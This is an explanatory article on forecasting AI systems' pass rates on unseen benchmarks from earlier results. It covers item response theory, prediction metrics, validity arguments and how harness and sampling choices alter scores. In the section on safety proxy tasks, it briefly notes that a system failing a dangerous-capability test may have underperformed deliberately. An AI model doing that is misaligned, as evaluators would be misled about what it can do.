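# Predicting AI performance on unseen tests from earlier test results

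## What it means to predict a pass rate on an unseen test

Predicting AI performance on an unseen test means using results from earlier tests to estimate what share of a new test an AI system will pass, before anyone runs the system on it. Developers need such estimates when they choose which version of a model to release. Buyers and regulators rely on them, often implicitly, whenever they treat published scores as evidence about work that the scores do not cover. Running the new test instead takes time and money. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) counts more than 40 tests in a typical model release and reports that some evaluations cost thousands of dollars and take several days. Companies, hospitals and schools usually have far smaller budgets than that, and AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* gives this as the motive for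 the competition.

### Systems, items and the score matrix

A *system* is an AI model in a fixed configuration, including its tools, its reasoning setting and its *harness*, the software that presents tasks to the model and collects its answers. The definition includes the configuration because it changes results. According to AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, the surrounding software affects how a model searches, uses tools and recovers from errors on tasks that take many steps. The competition therefore treats one model under two harnesses as two systems.

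An *item* is one question or task, which a system passes or fails. A *benchmark* is a published set of items with a fixed way of scoring, and a *battery* is a collection of benchmarks whose results people use together. The *pass rate* is the share of a test's items that a system passes.

These results fit in a table called a *score matrix*, with systems as rows and either items or whole benchmarks as columns. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, the textbook's matrix has 134 systems and 500 items, and nearly every cell holds a pass or a fail. Matrices that span many benchmarks are much emptier. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and filled 2,604 of the 11,172 cells, or 23.3%. The gaps are also not random. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems that grows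 over time, older models have results only on the earlier problems, so a gap in a model's row suggests that the model is old and probably weaker.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

A test can be unseen in four ways, and each leaves a different hole in the matrix.

| What is new | What earlier results supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Items, from an old benchmark | The system's own results on similar items | Whether the new items are as hard as the old ones |
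| The system | Other systems' results on the target benchmark | How able the new system is |
| The benchmark (*cold start*) | The system's results on other benchmarks | How hard the new benchmark is, and for which systems |
| Both system and benchmark | Other systems' results on other benchmarks | The system's ability and the benchmark's difficulty |

Predicting a pass rate involves some uncertainty even when the unseen test consists of new questions of the same kind as an old benchmark's. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the population need wider error margins because the published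 questions are only a sample of it. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the population, as NIST notes in *New Report*, a summary of the publication.

If a new system has a few results from other benchmarks, a forecaster predicting its pass rate on an old benchmark can use them to compare it with systems that have already taken that test. If the system has no scores yet, the forecaster has only facts such as its developer, size and release date.

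A cold start is harder in a different way, because no system has yet answered the new items and the forecaster has at most their text to go on. Forecasting gets easier once a few systems have taken the test, since their results show roughly where its pass rates lie. The last row of the table covers cases where neither the system nor the test is available, such as when a regulator asks today how next year's models will do on a benchmark that nobody has written yet.

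### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for human exams, gives these gaps a precise form. Its simplest member, the Rasch model of 1960, assigns each system one number, its *ability*, and each item one number, its *difficulty*. The chance of a pass depends only on the difference between them:

P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

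A system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. That chance is close to 100% when ability is far above the difficulty and close to 0% when it is far below.

Both numbers are in *logits*. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds, and in the Rasch model the logit of the chance of a pass is ability minus difficulty. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has a logit of 1.39 and 20% has a logit of −1.39. Because logits have no upper or lower limit, they are also convenient for pass rates, which bunch near 0% on hard benchmarks and near 100% on easy ones. A gain of 0.41 logits raises a pass rate of 50% to 60%, but a pass rate of 90% only to 93%. For this reason, Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert percentage scores to logits before fitting their prediction method.

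Suppose that every item on an old benchmark has difficulty 0 and that a system passes 80% of them. Its ability is then log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. On a new benchmark whose items all have difficulty 1, the system's ability exceeds the difficulty by 0.39, so it should pass about 60%.

If half the new items instead have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 4, the average difficulty is still 1. The system should pass about 97% of the easy half and 7% of the hard half, or about 52% overall. A forecaster who knew only the system's exact ability and the exact average difficulty would miss by eight points, so predicting a pass rate requires knowing the whole spread of difficulties.

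### Order and level

Add a weaker system that passed 50% of the same old benchmark, and so has ability 0. The model gives these pass rates on four possible new tests:

| Difficulty of the new items | Stronger system | Weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| All −2 | 97% | 88% |
| All 1 | 60% | 27% |
| Half −2, half 4 | 52% | 45% |
| All 4 | 7% | 2% |

The stronger system always scores higher, but its own pass rate falls from 97% to 7%. AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, explains this by dividing one system's odds of passing an item by another's. The item's difficulty cancels, leaving exp(ability of the first − ability of the second), which here is 4 for every item. Old scores can therefore establish which of two systems will do better on a new test without establishing their pass rates, which also depend on how hard the new items are. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*,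 similarly notes that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but neither may be much good if the items were trivially easy.

This holds only if the earlier tests gave both systems the same items, or items whose difficulties are known on a common scale. If one system scores 80% on one benchmark and another scores 50% on a different benchmark, we can't rank them from those scores alone.

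It also depends on the model, and real results depart from the Rasch model in several ways. Items differ in *discrimination*, meaning how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined, and statistical tests ruled out the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. This has little effect on the order, because the abler system stays ahead, though by varying margins, as long as higher ability helps on every item. Guessing affects the level more. If the items of difficulty 4 in the table were multiple-choice questions with four options, and a system guessed at random when it did not know the answer, the stronger system's 7% would become about 30%.

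Only an interaction between particular systems and particular items can change which of two systems does better. For example, a model may beat a rival on mathematics items but lose to it on coding items, and a single ability number can't represent that. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) handles this by giving each system and item a position in a shared space and letting the distance between them affect the chance of a pass.

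Experiments on real benchmarks mostly support the distinction between predicting the order of systems and predicting their level. When *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) changed the mix of test data in two datasets, models' rankings changed less than their absolute performance. In a more direct test, *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) estimated pass rates for 277 pairings of a system with a benchmark. Using each system's general level on its other benchmarks as the estimate gave a typical error of 20.3 points, slightly worse than the 19.7 points from guessing 50% every time. Adding other systems' results on the target benchmark, which indicate how hard it is, reduced the error to 14.3 points. Scores on other benchmarks are good at ordering systems, however. In a separate table of scores from the research group Epoch AI, they put 83% of pairs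 of recently released systems in the right order. The pass-rate and ordering results come from different data, and the pass-rate estimates based on general level used a crude summary of sparse scores, so a better method might predict the level more accurately.

Reading new items may not be a reliable way to judge their difficulty. Keller and colleagues estimated item difficulties from the answers of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the questions' writers had supplied.

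### How to score a prediction

The simplest measure is *absolute error* in percentage points. A forecast of 60% for a system that turns out to pass 52% is off by eight points. Researchers summarise these errors across many forecasts in different ways. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the median, which keeps a few large errors from dominating. Shan and colleagues report the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight by squaring each error before averaging. The same set of forecasts could have a median error of five points and a root-mean-square error of 15.

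The usual measure of how well a method predicts order is the share of pairs of systems it ranks correctly on a benchmark, where random guessing gets 50%. Near-ties lower this share, since a one-point difference between two systems may be noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore also give a figure with a five-point margin on the true scores, by which their method preserves 92.1% of rankings. Benchmarks with many systems also contribute far more pairs than benchmarks with few. Shan and colleagues asked three language models to estimate the pass rates of named systems, and the models ordered between 77% and 80% of pairs correctly when every pair counted equally, but between 71% and 75% when every benchmark counted equally. Neither way of counting measures level, so a forecaster who puts every system 30 points too high can still order all of them perfectly.

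Some methods predict the probability of passing each item instead of one pass rate for the whole test. The standard measure of these predictions is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes, with a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose the predictions for three items are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the system passes the first and fails the other two. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, and their mean is about 0.14. Predicting 0.5 for every item always gives a score of 0.25.

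A forecaster can predict the overall pass rate correctly and still get a poor Brier score. In the earlier example of a benchmark with an easy half and a hard half, a forecaster who predicts 0.52 for every item has the pass rate right but can expect a Brier score of about 0.25, no better than blind guessing. Predicting 0.97 for the easy items and 0.07 for the hard ones lowers the expected score to about 0.05. On a benchmark that a system passes 90% of the time, predicting 0.9 for every item gives a score of 0.09, so Brier scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare directly.

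*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a set of items a 70% chance of being passed, the system passes about 70% of them. The 2026 competition measures calibration by sorting predictions into ten equal bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and averaging the gap between prediction and outcome in each band, with more weight on bands that contain more predictions. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell easy items from hard ones, for example by predicting 0.52 for every item when the system passes 52% of them.

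### Baselines and held-out data

An error figure means little without the error of a simple rule to compare it with. A method that typically misses by 20 points, for example, does about as well as always guessing 50% did on the 277 pairings of Shan and colleagues.

A fair baseline depends on what the forecaster knows. A constant prediction of 50% needs no information, so it suits a cold start. For a new system on an old benchmark, the natural baseline is the *benchmark average*, the mean result of the systems that have already taken the test. It is often hard to beat because it reflects the benchmark's difficulty. Neither baseline can rank systems, since each predicts the same number for every system. The usual baseline for ranking is release date, with newer systems ranked above older ones. It ordered 64% of pairs correctly on the data where the language models ordered 77% to 80% correctly,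 so release date alone achieved about half of their improvement over random guessing.

Instead of predicting, one can also run the system on a few of the test's items. Shan and colleagues express the accuracy of an estimate as the number of the system's own graded answers that would give an equally accurate estimate. On the 277 pairings, the language-model estimates they used in the competition were worth about four answers, with an uncertainty range from zero to ten. Using these estimates therefore saves little where a single answer is cheap.

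All these comparisons need *held-out data*, results that the method does not see while its makers build and adjust it. A flexible method can reproduce the scores it was fitted to and still fail on the next one. What researchers hide determines which kind of "unseen" they are testing. *Toward more realistic drug–target interaction predictions* describes the same problem in predicting which drugs bind to which proteins. Most studies there hid random cells of a table whose rows and columns were otherwise known, but in practice chemists often want predictions for a drug or protein that is missing from the table. For AI systems, hiding random cells tests how well a method fills gaps, as in the matrix-completion studies. Researchers need to hide a benchmark's whole column to test a cold start, or a system's whole row to test predictions for an entirely new system.

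Hiding a column is not enough when the forecaster is a language model, because the model may have seen the results in its training data. Shan and colleagues checked this with eight benchmarks released after the training cutoff of Claude Opus 5.5, one of the language models they used. On these benchmarks, its estimates ordered only two percentage points more pairs correctly than release date did. The uncertainty range runs from one point worse to six points better, so the model may have had no advantage.

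## Arguments about when test results support a prediction

Held-out results show how well a prediction method has worked on past tests. To rely on the method for the next test, a forecaster must also assume that the next test resembles the past ones in the ways that affect the method's accuracy. Philosophers and measurement researchers have tried to state such assumptions exactly, so that others can check them.

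Much of this work starts from *argument-based validity*, an approach to educational testing that Samuel Messick set out in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined. In this approach, validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score, so the same score can support some claims and not others. A score of 70% on a law benchmark may be good evidence that a system will correctly answer about 70% of further questions from the same source, but weak evidence about how it will handle a law firm's research requests.

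Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning. They write the pattern as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement (M) supports an inference (I) only together with added assumptions (A). Anyone using a score should state the inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against them, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

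### New items of the same kind

The least demanding inference runs from a benchmark's items to new items of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this *generalisation* and give three conditions that together justify it:

- The items are independent of the model. Training a model on the items breaks this condition, and developers weaken it when they repeatedly use the same items to choose between models.
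- The items are independent draws from one distribution, which is also the source of the new items.
- There are enough items for the observed pass rate to lie close to the pass rate on the whole population.

Testing on more items gives a more precise estimate of a system's pass rate. If a system passes 70 of 100 items, its pass rate on all such items could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%. If it passes 700 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 67% to 73%.

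Independent sampling is harder to achieve. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that the tasks in SWE-bench come from a fixed mix of software repositories, and that tasks from one repository share a codebase that can raise or lower every model's results together. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading tier contained 13 models when the analysis treated tasks as independent, but only 4 when it allowed for correlation between tasks from the same repository.

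### From one test to another

Predicting a pass rate on a different test is *extrapolation*, which requires additional assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that performance stays similar across the other relevant tasks and sources of data, and that scores on one measure are informative about scores on others. Requiring similar performance comes close to assuming the conclusion, but forecasters can look for evidence of it by checking how much scores have changed between comparable tests in the past.

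For ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, the evidence supports predictions of how models will rank much better than predictions of how accurate they will be. In 2019, Recht and colleagues made a new version of the test by imitating the original procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image datasets have produced the same pattern, so Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that ImageNet scores support conclusions only about how models rank.

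Extrapolating from test results to everyday use is even harder, because there may be no fixed pool of items to sample. A user's next message depends on the model's last answer, the interface and the user's own choices. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) concludes that benchmark averages have no defensible interpretation when no one can justify the assumptions that connect evaluation data to future interactions.

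Warnings that a result may not carry over are more common than statements of when it does. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) noticed the same imbalance in research on applying experimental findings from one population to another. They wrote in *External Validity* that researchers prefer "to declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Their own work derives formal conditions that permit a transfer. According to *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), simple cases require only a basic operation, such as using the old result unchanged or recalibrating it for the new population.

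### Reweighting by type of task

For pass rates, the simplest recalibration adjusts for the mix of tasks. A forecaster sorts the items into types, finds the system's pass rate on each type in the old test, and averages those rates using the new test's mix:

predicted pass rate = sum over types of (share of the type in the new test × system's pass rate on that type)

Suppose an old test has 70% type A items and 30% type B items, and two systems both score 70% on it. One, the even system, passes 70% of each type, while the other, the uneven system, passes every type A item and no type B items. If half the items on a new test are type A and half are type B, weighting each system's pass rates by these shares gives a predicted score of 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 70% = 70% for the even system and 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50% for the uneven system.

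| Mix of the new test | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|
| 70% A, 30% B (as before) | 70% | 70% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 70% | 50% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 70% | 90% |
| All B | 70% | 0% |

The total scores were identical, so no one could have predicted any of these differences from them. Even which of the two systems scores higher depends on the mix. A developer who publishes only the total therefore withholds information that forecasters need.

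The formula assumes that the forecaster knows the new test's mix of item types, that the system, its harness and the grading stay the same, and that items of each type are as hard for the system as before. If the new items are harder, the formula will overestimate the system's score.

Every type in the new test must also occur in the old one. Suppose the new test is 40% type A, 40% type B and 20% type C, which the old test lacked. A system that scores 70% on both A and B should then score between 56% and 76%, depending on its unknown results on type C.

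Types that are rare in the old test cause a milder version of this problem. If 10 of 100 old items belong to a type that makes up 90% of the new test, the prediction depends almost entirely on those 10 items. For a system that passes 70% of every type, the prediction's standard error is about 13 points, compared with under 5 points if the new test had the same mix as the old one. Dividing the items into narrower types makes it more plausible that difficulty is constant within each type, but leaves fewer items per type.

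*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula to compare models trained on the old and corrected data from Enigmata, a puzzle benchmark. The corrections had slightly changed the mix of tasks, so the researchers reweighted the old pass rates for each family of puzzles to match the corrected mix. They describe the comparison as approximate because they did not run the old models on the corrected puzzles or with the corrected answer checkers.

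*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) weights individual items instead of sorting them into types. Each old item's weight is the estimated probability of its text in the new benchmark divided by its probability in the old one, so items typical of the new benchmark count for more. The method caps the weights to keep a few items from dominating the result. In tests with four Code Llama models, now several generations old, and nine programming benchmarks, its predictions of the share of tasks solved at the first attempt had an average error of 2.15%. The method needs every kind of prompt in the new benchmark to have some chance of appearing in the old one. It also reuses the old benchmark's grades, so it cannot account for stricter grading in the new one.

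The choice of weights can also make a benchmark average misleading to users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The spans stand for gaps in a model's knowledge. If users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, as Gans assumes, a benchmark that tests each gap equally often will understate the errors users encounter.

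### Rival descriptions of the same scores

A forecaster must choose the types before applying the reweighting formula, and old scores cannot settle that choice. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman described the general difficulty, which he called the new riddle of induction. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. An emerald is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. Both hypotheses fit all past observations, but they predict different colours for an emerald first examined after that date.

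Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the riddle to AI tests. Suppose a system does well on a benchmark in which every legal question comes with the text needed to answer it. One could describe the system as good at legal reasoning, or as good at answering legal questions when given the text. Both descriptions fit every scored item. But the first suggests that the system would also succeed at a research task in which it must find the current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations, while the second gives little reason to expect this.

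More questions of the same form may not help, since both descriptions would fit those too. Similarly, if the old test in the earlier example had contained only type A items, the uneven system would have scored 100%, and a thousand more type A items would not have revealed its failures on type B.

Goodman's own answer was to prefer descriptions with a record of successful predictions. Reynolds asks whether the evidence warrants extending a particular result to particular unobserved cases, which Reynolds calls *projectibility*, and does not rely on any single criterion to decide. Evaluators can sample the target cases directly (though not in a cold start), vary features that might change the result, draw on background knowledge, and check whether earlier patterns held for other systems, places and periods.

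### When two sound inferences do not join

Predictions about real work often combine several studies. One might show that a benchmark score predicts the quality of a system's drafts, and another that human reviewers catch most errors in drafts. Together, they might be used to predict the quality of the final work. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step does not by itself justify the combined conclusion.

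Test results for separate steps can all be accurate and still miss a serious failure. In an invented example from the paper, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant text, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from an application that has to find the relevant text itself. Both findings could be true even if 20% of the final memos were defective because the application had left out a controlling case. The benchmark does not test searching, and the lawyers' study counts only fabricated citations, so neither would detect the omissions.

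Reynolds proposes an audit to find such gaps. For each pair of neighbouring steps, the auditor compares what the earlier study reached with what the later one started from, in five fields. Reynolds's example of a mismatch is a benchmark and a law firm's use of an AI research tool, both of which people might describe as "legal tasks":

| Field | Benchmark | Law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A named build of the model | The model with its search index, prompts and review by a lawyer |
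| Population | Unseen questions written from set templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's records |
| Conditions | The benchmark's prompt, tools and scorer | The firm's database and review instructions |
| Outcome | A correct answer | A substantive defect left in the final memo |
| Period | The date of the evaluation | The next six months |

Each difference needs its own evidence. If the fields match, the auditor then checks that the studies' assumptions are compatible, including those about any factor that changes how strong an effect is. The auditor also checks that the combined prediction includes the uncertainty of both studies and accounts for shared data or related models.

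A combination can fail these further checks even when all five fields match. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of a draft and Z the state of the final memo. The correct way to combine the steps is

P(Z | B) = sum over d of P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The review study gives only P(Z | D), the chance of each final result given the state of the draft, averaged over all systems. Using it for a system with a known benchmark score is safe only if, once the state of the draft is known, the score carries no further information about how well review works.

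Suppose that two systems each draft 100 memos. The higher-scoring system produces 10 defective memos and the lower-scoring system produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of these 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to both systems predicts that reviewers will miss one defective memo from the higher-scoring system and four from the lower-scoring one. But the rate may differ between the systems. If the higher-scoring system's defects are mostly missing cases, reviewers might catch only 5 of its 10 defective memos. If the lower-scoring system's defects are invented citations, they might catch all 40. Reviewers would then miss five defective memos from the higher-scoring system and none from the lower-scoring one. The prediction would rank the systems in the wrong order, even though the defect counts and the overall catch rate were accurate.

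A firm can avoid the chain by testing the complete tool on its own requests. Reynolds works through such a study with invented results. Of 200 reviewed memos on termination clauses, one has a defect, so the firm can be 95% confident that the defect rate is within its 3% limit. Of 200 memos on reasonable notice, 18 have defects, a rate of 9%, which is clearly over the limit. The firm can act on these findings without knowing whether the model has a general capacity for legal reasoning. Testing whether the benchmark predicts performance at the firm would require several systems with different benchmark scores, and this study includes only one system.

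### Theories of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability already relies on a theory of what capability is, and should state it. They compare five such theories from human testing.

Most AI evaluations implicitly use classical test theory, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and the average across items measures capability. Item response theory instead estimates ability from the pattern of items a system passes. Cognitive diagnostic models represent ability as a set of separate skills and specify which skills each item needs. Bayesian network skill models add dependencies between the skills. Response-time models also use the time taken to answer, which for an AI system might mean the amount of computation it uses.

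These theories can give different predictions from the same results. Suppose the uneven system from the earlier example faces new items that combine A and B. The old test had no such items, so the reweighting formula cannot give a prediction. Under a diagnostic model in which an item requires every relevant skill, the system should fail nearly all of the new items, apart from lucky guesses, while under one in which any relevant skill is enough, it should pass nearly all of them, apart from slips. Without items that involve both skills, the old results cannot show which diagnostic model is right.

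Jo and Wilson applied four of the theories to seven open models on eight language tasks. Averaging and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order. But one model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Estimates of social reasoning skill were markedly higher under the network model, in which a lack of world knowledge could explain some failures instead.

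All these theories treat a test-taker's unexplained errors as random. This assumption fits AI systems poorly because their results shift systematically with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the preceding conversation. Most benchmarks have only one wording per question, and the same people or process usually produced all the wordings, so these effects may not average out. A new test in a different style could therefore shift a system's overall pass rate, even if it covers the same material.

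One objection is that benchmarks should predict real outcomes, whether or not anyone can interpret the underlying skills. Jo and Wilson reply that prediction and interpretation complement each other, since an explicit theory clarifies what a score is meant to predict. But a theory is worth its added complexity for forecasting a pass rate only if it predicts held-out results better than simpler methods.

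### Proxy tasks and failed tests

Safety evaluations need especially strong assumptions, because evaluators often cannot test the dangerous activity itself. They use *proxy tasks* instead, such as exploiting a flaw in a practice program to estimate a system's ability to carry out a real cyberattack. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), evaluators of an existing model assume that they have considered every relevant threat, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that their *elicitation*, the effort to get the model's best performance, is adequate.

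Forecasts about future models also assume that certain warning abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, far enough ahead for evaluators to notice them. They assume too that evaluators can track everything that improves models and turn that information into accurate forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions. They want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate.

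Under one strict standard, a proxy is valid only if any system that fails it is unable to do the dangerous task. The argument therefore fails if a system could do the dangerous task some other way, without being able to pass the proxy. A forecaster predicting a pass rate needs only a reasonably stable relation between proxy and target, and can tolerate rare exceptions.

Failing a test is weaker evidence that a system lacks an ability than passing is that it has one, because results depend on elicitation, meaning how testers draw out what the system can do. A system that completes a task has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, unless it guessed or had seen the answer. A system that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts, or it may have underperformed deliberately. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic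 risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. Its main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws in an early test. When testers changed the software around the model, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

Failing a test can be strong evidence that a system can't do a task, but only if there is good reason to trust the elicitation. Suppose that half of all systems can do a task. Because elicitation is imperfect, a capable system passes the test 60% of the time, while an incapable one passes by luck 5% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a system is capable from 50% to 92%, but a failure lowers it only to 30%. If better elicitation let capable systems pass 95% of the time, a failure would lower the probability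 to 5%.

This matters less for predicting a new test under fixed conditions. GPT-4 Turbo with the new software counts here as a different system, so its 71% result does not make 5% a bad estimate for the original configuration. The early result becomes misleading when someone uses it to predict how the model will perform with better tools.

### Objections to the argument-based approach

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that Messick and Kane's approach offers little help in defining what a test measures. An evaluator could carefully list the assumptions behind a claim about "reasoning" without defining reasoning. Freiesleben prefers a *nomological network*, which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. It defines an ability by its expected relations to specific tasks and to other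 abilities. In one such network, reasoning includes continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, is positively related to working memory, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers can then test these expectations statistically.

Reynolds replies that the audit does not need a definition of reasoning, because it concerns inferences from some observed results to others. Even a well-supported claim that a model can reason would not show how the model performs with a search tool, or whether lawyers catch its errors. This reply works when an evaluator can collect results from the target setting. In a cold start, a forecaster has no such results and must decide which old benchmarks are relevant to the new one. A tested account of how abilities relate could help with that choice, so the objection is stronger in that case.

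Another objection is that the audit adds nothing to Kane's approach, which already requires evaluators to justify every assumption in an argument. Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework can accommodate assumptions about how the steps connect. But Kane's principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link presupposes that the steps form a chain. In AI evaluation, different organisations often produce the steps separately and someone else combines them later. The audit is a systematic way to check whether the steps connect. Its practical benefit is unproven, and Reynolds suggests comparing how many failures evaluators detect, and what they decide, with and without the audit.

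## Audits and re-tests of the scores that predictions start from

If a score is wrong, a prediction based on it will be wrong too, even when the argument for extending the score to a new test is sound. Researchers have looked for errors in scores by repeating tests, rebuilding them and checking their items by hand.

### Sampling error

A pass rate depends partly on which items happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error, the typical size of this variation, where p is the pass rate and n is the number of items:

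standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 70% pass rate is about 4.6 percentage points on a 100-item test and about 1.4 points on a 1,000-item test.

The formula is unreliable on small tests. If a system passes all 20 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, although a system with a true pass rate of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

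The formula also assumes that items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages, and a system that misreads a passage may fail several questions. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) found a similar effect in GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each mathematics problem from a template. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the formula gave a standard error of about 3.4 points, but the actual spread was 9.2 points. A rough correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of items per template and ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same template. Here the factor was 2.77, which raised the estimate to 9.4 points.

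When two systems take the same items, luck affects their order less than their individual scores, because an unusually hard set of items lowers both scores. Suppose each system's score has a standard error of 4.6 points. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the scores would have a standard error of 6.5 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the difference would have a standard error of 4.6 points.

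Few benchmark papers report any of this. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 17.1% chose any of their items by random sampling, although the formula treats the items as a random sample. Other ways of choosing items can limit what a score predicts. For example, AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so its scores may not predict results on similar problems with larger numbers. The review's percentages are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them coded.

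### Harness and settings

A developer and an outside evaluator can get different scores for the same model because they use different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, under a standard harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, its developer's harness. On a smaller coding benchmark, one model's score varied by nearly 48 points between harnesses.

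A model can score lower with a harness that uses more computation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model scored 52.1% with one harness and 57.8% with another, and the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as much input text.

Some of the largest score gaps between harnesses may have more to do with how evaluators connect a harness to a benchmark than with the harness itself. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. In the paper's own experiments on a set of hard tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed just as many. Particular pairings of model and harness still showed real differences. Forecasters should therefore check how many times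 the evaluators ran each system before assuming that a change of harness matters.

Harnesses can also change how models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different harnesses ranked the same models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but 0.15 (uncertainty range 0.00 to 0.58) on Online Mind2Web. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, the model Seed2.1 Pro did better under the Codex harness in biology and chemistry but better under Claude Code in physics, so no single correction for the harness would fit both results.

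Small samples can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness's prompting method moved one model's average reward by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking of three models. Each combination was tested on only 15 tasks, so the largest change was equivalent to four tasks.

A model's sampling settings also affect its score. Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the items, from one-third to 1. Its expected score is 67%. At a sampling temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every item right on which that chance was above one-half. Its expected score rises to 75%, although the model itself is unchanged.

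Comparisons sometimes mix reasoning settings. In the first version of *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests program optimisation, two models ran at maximum reasoning effort and the others at high effort. The benchmark's treatment of missing results also affects scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.4% if its missing results on three of the 32 tasks count as failures, and 65.6% if those tasks are excluded. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5's results for those three tasks would give 65.2%, but that score would describe a system of two models.

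Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 items and significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. Leaving out 16 items could change an 80% score by about three points at most, but the upgrade could have a larger effect. A forecaster who treats Epoch AI's scores from before and after the upgrade as one series may attribute gains from the harness to the models.

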